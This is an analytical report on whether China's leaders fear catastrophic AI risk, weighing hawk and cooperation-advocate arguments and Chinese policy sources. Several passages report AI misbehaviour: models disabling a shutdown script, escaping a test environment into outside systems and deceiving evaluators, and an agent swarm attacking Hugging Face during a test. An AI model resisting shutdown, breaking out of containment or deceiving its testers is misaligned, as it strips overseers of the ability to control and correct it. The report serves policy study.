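# Does China's leadership fear catastrophic AI risk? The rival readings and their evidence

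## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through systems acting on their own. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, so people who take that risk seriously have to judge whether China's leaders share their worry and would act on it. Their judgments differ, sometimes sharply, even though both sides rely on much the same evidence: Xi Jinping's speeches, party documents, safety rules, diplomatic proposals and the models that Chinese companies release.

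Both sides can draw quotations from a single day, 14 September 2026. That day TC260, a Chinese standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the third edition of its guidance on AI risk, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and it urges vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also lists incidents from industry reports, including models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The 2024 and 2025 editions had already described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to CNA's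 *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

On the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the American AI executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who had called over the weekend for slower development of the most advanced systems. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

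The English wording makes it look as if the diplomats dismissed the worry of the regulator's committee. The Chinese is closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds", and Chinese state outlets differ on the question that prompted it. Zhu and Wang's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026), for the state broadcaster, describes a question about American companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States. Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), for the Xinhua news agency, describes a question about the calls to slow down. Amodei's essay contained both ideas, so Guo may have been rejecting the slowdown or the claim that China is dangerous, or he may not have cared to separate them. A day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

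### The two camps, and who falls outside them

In this report, "hawks" and "cooperation advocates" both worry about catastrophic AI risk. Hawks doubt that Chinese concern about the risk would restrain China, so they want the United States to keep its lead. Cooperation advocates think Chinese concern is, or can become, real enough to support agreements. In Washington, "China hawk" usually has a much broader meaning.

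Amodei is a prominent hawk in this sense. In his essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. He also wrote in the essay that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". A hawk can therefore want a deal with China, but want to be ahead when negotiating it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, is closer to the other pole. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, describes his proposals for an AI safety hotline, joint working groups, and shared research on controlling models wherever the gain in safety clearly exceeds the risk of spreading capabilities.

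Donald Trump belongs to neither camp. AP reported that he played down the calls to slow AI development and told the public that "whoever wins AI, wins". By Zheng's account, Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the warnings as doomsday talk. People who hold this view may support many of the same policies as hawks, but their argument depends little on whether China is sincere, because they don't believe in the catastrophic risk. The difference would show if China were certain to keep to a limit on dangerous AI. A hawk would then have a strong reason to reconsider the race, while someone who dismisses the risk would see no point in the limit.

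### Belief, priority, commitment

"Does China care about AI risk?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The question of belief is whether the leaders think catastrophic risk is real. The question of priority is whether it outranks their other aims when they conflict. The question of commitment is whether they would accept binding limits on what China itself may build or deploy.

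Most of the quotations that circulate concern whether China’s leaders believe in catastrophic AI risk, and the rival camps are not always far apart on that. It is harder to settle how much priority the leaders give it. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Framework 3.0 calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risk in the same paragraph that makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Chinese policy advisers express this ordering with an old party phrase, which Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Leaders who hold to that phrase can still fear losing control of AI, provided they have a greater or more immediate fear of falling behind.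 Mint (2026) found engineers at Chinese labs who regarded an AI apocalypse as more of a concern for the front-runners, since they themselves still trailed the Americans by months or more.

Two people who agree completely about belief can still disagree about the next step, commitment. Suppose both conclude from Framework 3.0 that its drafters fear systems that deceive their testers. One expects this fear to make the government accept outside limits once the danger looks close enough. The other expects the government to tighten control at home, keep foreigners out of its data centres and keep building, because it would not leave a dangerous technology to a rival. The framework does not settle which of them is right. CNA noted that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has proposed, and relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed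 standards and outside testing.

A government with no great fear of AI might also accept limits, either because they slow a rival that is ahead or because signing secures it a place among the countries writing the rules.

Whether China's leaders believe in the risk affects which agreements look feasible. If they do not, an American slowdown mostly gives away a lead. If they do but rank it below catching up, the agreements within reach are probably those that demand little of either side, such as a hotline for accidents or an exchange of testing methods. A joint ceiling on capabilities is worth negotiating only if Beijing would accept being bound by it, though good enough means of checking compliance might reduce the need to trust its sincerity. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, judged binding agreements unlikely in 2024 but saw room for narrow technical work, provided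 both governments recognised a common threat. He cited as a precedent American sharing of technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. American hawks suspect that Beijing uses talk of safety for competitive advantage, and Zheng, writing for a Chinese business outlet, does not rule out that American labs do the same, finding it very odd that they warn of disaster and keep racing.

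### How Chinese sources rank

A quotation from "China" may come from the party's highest body or from a newspaper columnist, and the first deserves much more weight. The usual order, from most to least authoritative, is roughly as follows.

1. A decision of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 senior officials at the top of the Communist Party. These texts go through long drafting, and a phrase that survives it commits the whole apparatus. The decision of the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, included a call for AI safety oversight.
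2. A speech or signed text by Xi Jinping. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.
3. A Politburo readout, the summary that state media publish after the party's top two dozen or so leaders meet or hold a study session. Readouts are short and heavily edited, so an omission is hard to interpret.
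4. A ministry document. This level is wide, with binding regulations at its upper end and guidance at its lower. Framework 3.0 sits low, since a standards committee issued it. Asked about its lack of legal force in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng answered that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.
5. *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. When it prints a text by Xi, the text has Xi's rank and not the journal's.
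6. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, often useful as a gloss on a higher document.
7. The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid from the same publishing house. It is a guide to the tone that officials tolerate and a poor guide to policy.
8. An individual scientist, who speaks for himself, though some have the ear of officials. Academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks senior scientists have a stronger voice in policy there than in the United States.

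It is easy to misjudge a statement's rank, for example by taking a tabloid's line for the government's. Mint's account of 14 September says that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo, placed the American calls in a "Cold War playbook". AP and CNA trace that phrase to an editorial the day before in the tabloid *Global Times*, and it does not appear in Xinhua's version of Guo's remarks.

The higher-ranked sources tend to give less detail about the danger. The plenum gave AI safety one clause, while Framework 3.0 runs to dozens of pages and discusses models that trick their evaluators. Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, went further in a 2021 paper. He and his co-authors wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion (an AI improving itself far past human ability) would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. A hawk can discount the most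 detailed warnings because they come from the people with the least power to bind the state, and a cooperation advocate can reply that leaders in any country seldom discuss technical failure modes.

Tracking how an idea moves up the ranking helps with this problem. Sheehan traces one phrase, that AI should stay under human control, from an expert committee's 2021 ethics document to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. He calls the 2021 document soft law from a single ministry. By July 2026 the phrase had appeared in a speech by Xi himself. This rise is better evidence that the idea has official backing than any one of the documents, but it doesn't show what the leaders mean by control.

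### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English readers tend to take safety to mean protection from accidents and security to mean protection from enemies. In Chinese policy language, readers often have to infer from context which is meant.

Framework 3.0 contains a short formula, 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, that can go into English in two ways:

- "Strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable."
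- "Strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is secure and controllable."

A cooperation advocate would like the first translation, which could come from an American lab's safety policy. The second could come from a ministry worried about foreign chips, hostile hackers and forbidden political content. Official English does not settle which meaning is intended. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) uses "secure and controllable" in summarising Xi's July speech, apparently for the same formula, but in September PTI quoted Guo as promising AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Sheehan notes that senior leaders used similar wording for years when the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, with little sign of concern about AI systems'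 technical safety.

The drafters often mean both at once. Framework 3.0's *anquan* risks include models that deceive evaluators and, a few pages later, unnamed countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that same weekend listing six main risks from AI, one of them to the security of China's political regime. Anyone who counts uses of *anquan* as evidence of worry about catastrophe will therefore also count a good deal of worry about censorship and sanctions.

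The surrounding text is the best guide to resolving the ambiguity. Sheehan reads the Third Plenum clause as concerning large-scale threats to public safety because it appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. The more specific term *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", also helps. In English-language debates, "loss of control" usually means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them or shut them down. But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so *shikong* must also be read in context.

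### What a statement or an act is worth as evidence

Even an accurately translated statement from a senior speaker may be weak evidence of what the speaker believes, because it may be cheap talk, a statement that an insincere speaker could make about as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would find too burdensome to copy. China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from a 2023 summit in Britain, is close to cheap talk. Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that China had another reason to sign, which was its fear of being excluded from international rule-making.

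A sacrifice signals fear of catastrophe only if a government without that fear would be less likely to make it. In 2023, according to CNA, Chinese companies held back chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules. The delay was a real sacrifice, but a government worried only about chatbots' political output would have accepted it too. The episode is decent evidence that Beijing will slow a product when it wants to, but weak evidence that it fears catastrophe.

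The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a single number, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It is part of a simple rule for changing one's mind.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Cheap talk has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it barely changes the odds. A costly signal has a ratio well above one. An observation with a ratio below one counts against the hypothesis.

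Two readers who agree on the likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if they started with very different views, and this probably explains much of the disagreement between hawks and cooperation advocates. The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. A detailed passage on rogue AI in a Chinese framework may be fairly strong evidence of belief among its drafters but almost no evidence of commitment by the Politburo. Multiplying the ratios for several documents works only if the documents do not simply copy one another. Chinese officials routinely repeat Xi's set phrases, so twenty documents that call for "controllable" AI may be little more evidence than the speech they quote.

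## The hawks' case that Chinese concern will not restrain China

Hawks discount Chinese concern about AI risk for three different reasons. Some think China's leaders do not believe in catastrophic AI risk and talk about it for advantage. Others accept that the leaders believe in it but think they put growth, rivalry with the United States and the party's hold on power first. A third group thinks the leaders' beliefs hardly matter, because a Chinese lead in AI would itself be a catastrophe. A frank speech by Xi on runaway AI ought to sway the first group. It would do much less to sway the second, and the third could accept all of it and still want the same policy.

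### Disbelief and low priority

The simplest of these claims, that China's concern is feigned, is also the hardest to sustain. Its best support is that China has a motive to pretend. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. That makes China's calls for caution weak evidence of fear, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Regulators can use TC260's framework to assess Chinese companies, which suggests that it wasn't written only to mislead foreigners.

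It is easier to argue that China's leaders believe in the risk but rank it low. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds software flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reported. In August 2026 one of them, Z.AI, said it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years pursuing AI that can improve itself. In his speech that month, Xi followed his call for human control with a warning against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a criticism of American limits on chip sales.

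Tang also promised heavy spending on "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach decisions. American companies are likewise racing to build systems they fear, so racing is poor evidence that a developer doubts the danger. But the comparison supports the hawks' conclusion, because if sincere fear has not stopped American developers, fear in Beijing may not stop Chinese developers either.

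Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gave Mint a different explanation: people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese priorities could shift as Chinese models catch up, though a hawk would answer that the shift may come too late.

### Institutions that handle accidents badly

Even if China's leaders fear an AI disaster, their system might be bad at preventing one. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argue this in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state at first cannot manage, or mismanages. They treat human extinction separately, so their examples include engineered pathogens, financial meltdowns and accidental exchanges of weapons.

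Drexel and Withers survey the technical dangers and conclude that the most underappreciated feature of catastrophic AI risk is the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". They cite the party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. These can reinforce one another. Pressure for quick results encourages risky projects, and when one fails, censorship keeps other engineers from learning why, so they may repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

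Their evidence comes mostly from outside AI. They cite the Great Leap Forward, the commercial satellite launch industry and the handling of COVID-19, along with a 2022 Ipsos survey in which Chinese respondents were the most optimistic in the world about AI. Hannah Kelley, speaking alongside Drexel in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, put the share of optimists at about 80% in China and about 35% in the United States. She worried about a loose safety culture and a state that makes the public forget its disasters, but did not think optimism dangerous by itself.

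The report is from June 2024, before the Third Plenum and all three editions of TC260's framework. Even then, Drexel and Withers noted some "budding" awareness of AI safety in China. More recent evidence for their view comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the matter. Its *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

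The best-known AI accident of 2026 was American, which counts against the report's thesis. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A defender of the report can say, perhaps correctly, that China would have hidden an accident of its own, but a hidden accident cannot count as evidence for the thesis until someone finds it.

Drexel and Withers also argue that countries that think they are slightly behind in a technological race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up. This should trouble other hawks, because the American lead could make a Chinese accident more likely even as it protects the United States from Chinese dominance.

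### A Chinese lead as the catastrophe

In June 2024, *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, popularized the argument that a Chinese lead in AI would be disastrous whatever Beijing believes. He argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that a dictatorship must not get it first. He also argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time for safety work that it would skip in a close race. He expected China to negotiate once it saw that it could not win. The fear of a Chinese lead predates his essays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country with human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance.

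In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still fears a Chinese lead but asks American companies to slow down, for two reasons. He believes progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He wants outside evaluators embedded in every leading AI company, and he wants companies in democracies to share limits on the pace of progress. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

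*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the essay's central passage on China. In it, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoid the risks, he writes, they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this argument, Chinese success at AI safety is not reassuring, because it would give the party a working weapon.

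Amodei therefore wants the United States to back up its limits on chip sales by cracking down on smuggling and on unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as writing that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic has long centred its case on chips. In Senate testimony, the company's Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

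Amodei calls for both a slowdown and a preserved lead in the same essay because the lead limits how long the slowdown can last. As Bauschard reports the argument, democracies that slow down by more than their lead will fall behind Chinese projects. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend at most eight months on extra safety work. Chip controls slow China and so allow more time for that work.

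The American lead looks small for the delay Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead, and hoped that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip precautions, so a delay that used up the whole lead would recreate the problem. The lead may also widen too late. Amodei expects his measures to widen it significantly over three to five years, according to a Global Times text in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Yet he fears that a swarm able to take over the internet could be 6 to 12 months away.

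American labs could slow down for longer without losing their lead if Chinese progress depended heavily on American progress. *America First*, a Substack essay, describes a scenario in which American labs slow down together and keep their lead because the models Chinese labs learn from also improve more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

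Amodei held to his position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described his international aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the new US–China hotline for AI incidents. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also fears AI catastrophe, shares the fear of a Chinese victory but objected to the order of steps, because he wants to test Beijing's willingness to make a deal before assuming it will refuse. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. He would resume only if Beijing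 seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

A central disagreement is whether a large American lead would make a deal with China easier. Anthropic thinks talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, though he too wants the United States to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Bauschard worries that China might do something worse than refuse, citing a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

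Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as something that may escape control, except when China has it. The passage he quotes partly contradicts this, since it names alignment failure in Chinese projects before it mentions drones. He makes a stronger point when he asks what a "lead" means. A better model does not by itself provide minerals or drone factories, and Amodei's argument requires an advantage large and lasting enough to defeat the other side's defences.

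### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is pessimistic about agreements for a reason that would hold even if China were sincere. The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise of further talks. According to VOA, McGuire said these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

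McGuire's diagnosis gives some support to Anthropic's strategy, because China might bargain differently if it lost hope of catching up. But a wide lead might also prompt the desperate risk-taking that Drexel and Withers describe.

### The argument from broken promises

Hawks often add that China has broken its word before. NIPP draws parallels with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control. The two Chinese cases cited most often both date from Xi's visit to the White House on 25 September 2015.

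That day the American and Chinese governments each promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to benefit their own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked, though the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of violating the agreement, which China denied. FireEye's dates weaken the usual reply that the pledge worked for a while and broke down as relations collapsed into a trade war, because something other than the pledge had started the decline. Plausible causes include the American indictments of Chinese officers in 2014 and the threat of sanctions before Xi's visit.

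The accusation took a new form in September 2026, when the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, AP reported. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It is far from clear that the 2015 pledge covers distillation.

During the same 2015 visit, Xi said of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea, that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the think tank CSIS, published satellite images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's outposts there, and reports of missiles followed in 2018. Chinese officials reply that the weapons are defensive and that American naval patrols had raised the threat. Xi had also stated only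 an intention, signed nothing, and left "militarization" undefined. These points make his statement technically defensible, but they do little for trust, because most listeners in 2015 would not have expected missiles.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this record could lower confidence in a Chinese promise about AI. Suppose a government that would cheat on an AI agreement breaks pledges like these 80% of the time, and one that would comply breaks them 40% of the time. A broken pledge is then twice as likely from a government that would cheat, so one broken pledge raises the probability of cheating from 50% to about 67%. A second would raise it to 80% if the cases were independent. The true shift should be smaller, because the same leader made both statements on one visit and hawks cite them because they failed. A fair count would include the promises that China kept.

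The temptation to cheat would also differ. China gained from stealing designs and fortifying islands, and neither the designs nor the islands put it in much danger. Secret work on more powerful AI would bring larger gains, but a leader who believed that such a system might escape control would be endangering his own rule by cheating. The argument from broken promises is strongest if Xi does not believe in the risk, or thinks his engineers can manage it. If he does believe in it, the 2015 cases are weaker evidence that he would cheat, though they are still a good reason to define an agreement's terms precisely and penalize violations.

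## The cooperation advocates' case that the concern is real and usable

Cooperation advocates argue that Xi has good reason to believe in the risk, because a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has selfish reasons to fear a machine that nobody can correct or switch off. They add that official Chinese language about AI risk has grown more specific over several years, and that the state already regulates its AI companies, so it could act on any concern it has. Where China has not cooperated with the United States on safety, they partly blame American hostility, and they think it unfair to treat the lack of cooperation as proof of indifference.

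Xi's July 2026 speech gives the argument from control some support. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, discussed it in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In her reading, the party treats human control as a precondition for everything else it wants from AI. She noted that Xi went beyond the stock word "controllable" and spoke of "loss of control", his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. But she found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI the way Western safety researchers do.

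In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or cover it in a catch-all phrase. She thinks Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it up as they neared the frontier. She also sees a commercial motive, to reassure the foreign markets where Chinese models compete. The trend has also been uneven. After the Third Plenum in 2024, Sheehan found an official explainer that described AI's risks in terms of jobs, privacy and international norms, while a *People's Daily* op-ed called for research into "frontier safety technology".

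The regulations show that China can act, but they are weaker evidence of its motives. Its first AI rules required companies to evaluate the safety or security of their algorithms, but Sheehan says the aim was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Officials could use the same regulatory tools against other dangers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, told DigiChina that she expects more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Lu says the requirements on foundation models (the general-purpose systems that applications are built on) are modest for now.

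### MIRI's list of promising signals

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence for this case in a short list of quotations. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. It wants an international halt, so it has an interest in showing that China could be a partner in one. MIRI first published the memo in April 2026 and has revised it twice since.

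MIRI says it has compiled key statements that demonstrate a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The October edition has 13 entries. Eight quote or describe officials and official texts, from Xi down to TC260, including the Bletchley Declaration. The other five rely mainly on scholars. Two of those are about Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and MIRI took one of his starkest remarks from an interview by Concordia AI, the Beijing safety group that Brian Tse runs.

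The officials in the memo speak of "loss of control", risks "beyond human control" and a runaway horse, and TC260 adds recursive self-improvement. Only the scholars use the words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence". A hurried reader could easily conclude that the Chinese government had warned of human extinction, when that warning came from Zeng.

The revisions improved the memo. In April, MIRI had no statement by Xi about runaway AI, and relied on *The Economist*, which had judged in 2024 that Xi took the "doomers" seriously. In July, MIRI dropped the magazine's judgment and put Xi's new speech at the top, introducing it with the claim that he had warned AI could escape human control. The October edition omits that gloss and leaves Xi's words to stand alone. It also adds TC260's third framework and corrects the founding date of CnAISDA, which MIRI calls China's AI safety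 institute, from June to February 2025. (The body's full name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, so even here safety shares the title with growth.)

A hawk can object that anyone could assemble a list like this by choosing favourable quotations. The full text of the speech in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) gives some support to this objection. MIRI's entry joins phrases from three separate passages and omits Xi's call to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" in AI. It also omits his complaint about overstretching national security, which directly follows the line about human control. The "consensus-based global governance framework" that MIRI quotes comes from a passage on the United Nations and the Global South, where Xi also wants countries to coordinate their development strategies and technical standards. He may also have had limits on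 dangerous AI in mind, but he didn't mention them there.

MIRI's opening claim, that China has signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017, has a similar problem. Its source is that year's national AI plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the same plan.

Cooperation advocates reply to the hawk that none of these cuts reverses Xi's meaning. He did call for measures against loss of control, which is enough to refute the claim that Chinese leaders never mention the subject. Outsiders also have little other evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing deliberates in private, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules.

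This supports using public statements but does little to justify using only the encouraging ones. China's government publishes so much that someone looking for a dozen anxious sentences could probably find them whether or not its leaders were anxious, so the length of MIRI's list is weak evidence. The change over time is stronger evidence, because selective quotation cannot create a first mention. Arcesati, who follows Chinese technology policy professionally, knew of no earlier case in which Xi had spoken of losing control of AI.

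### Who is racing

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made one of the fullest cases against American talk of a race in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. Instead, they argue, the leaders mainly want to spread AI through the economy to help the country move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but they did see a race among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

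Transformer, whose article draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true, and Transformer allows that some who talk of a race have legitimate concerns.

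Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the idea of an AI race could be self-fulfilling, since Beijing has more reason to race if Washington acts as though a race is under way. The Wire China essay lists some of the damage to cooperation so far. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted a forum on frontier safety with Western scientists in 2023, on a trade blacklist. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the American AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

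That is one remark at one meeting, but it describes a plausible mechanism, since officials in any country find it harder to recommend caution when a rival announces that it means to win. American hostility can explain China's absence from an international meeting, but it does much less to explain why so few leading Chinese labs had published safety test results when Anthropic counted them, because the labs didn't need American permission to publish.

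Developments over the past year have weakened the claim that China is not racing. Within three weeks of the essay, NBC News reported that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre. Z.AI's two-year push for self-improving AI followed. These are companies, however, and the government may have other priorities. Transformer reports that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

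Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they qualify their judgment of its behaviour with "at any rate in public". They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Such controls may be coming, as Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. She cannot tell whether Beijing would do so for safety or to avoid leaking know-how.

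A good part of China's restraint may come from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international AI governance at Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on scale and AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A hawk would conclude that export controls are working and that loosening them would produce the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh says is missing.

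### Already worried, or open to persuasion

Cooperation advocates make a strong claim, that China's leaders already fear an AI catastrophe, and a weak one, that they could come to fear it, much as American leaders could. Advocates often switch between the two without distinguishing them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't fit the strong claim well. Leaders who doubt that AGI is near, and who treat AI roughly as they would treat electricity, have little reason to fear superintelligence. When they speak of losing control, they may be sincerely worried about agents misbehaving in a power grid or a bank, without expecting AI to overpower humanity. So evidence that Beijing isn't racing because it isn't thinking about superintelligence also weakens the case that Beijing already fears it.

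The weak claim avoids this difficulty and needs less evidence, since it requires only that leaders listen to worried people and can change their minds. The scientists in MIRI's memo are more relevant to this claim because some of them advise the government. Lu's account also supports it, since it suggests that concern rises as Chinese models improve.

The American comparison is encouraging up to a point. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had held with two Chinese scientists by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within days, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. By September the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. American policy moved quite far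 in those five months, but only towards talking, and Trump still treated AI as a race to be won.

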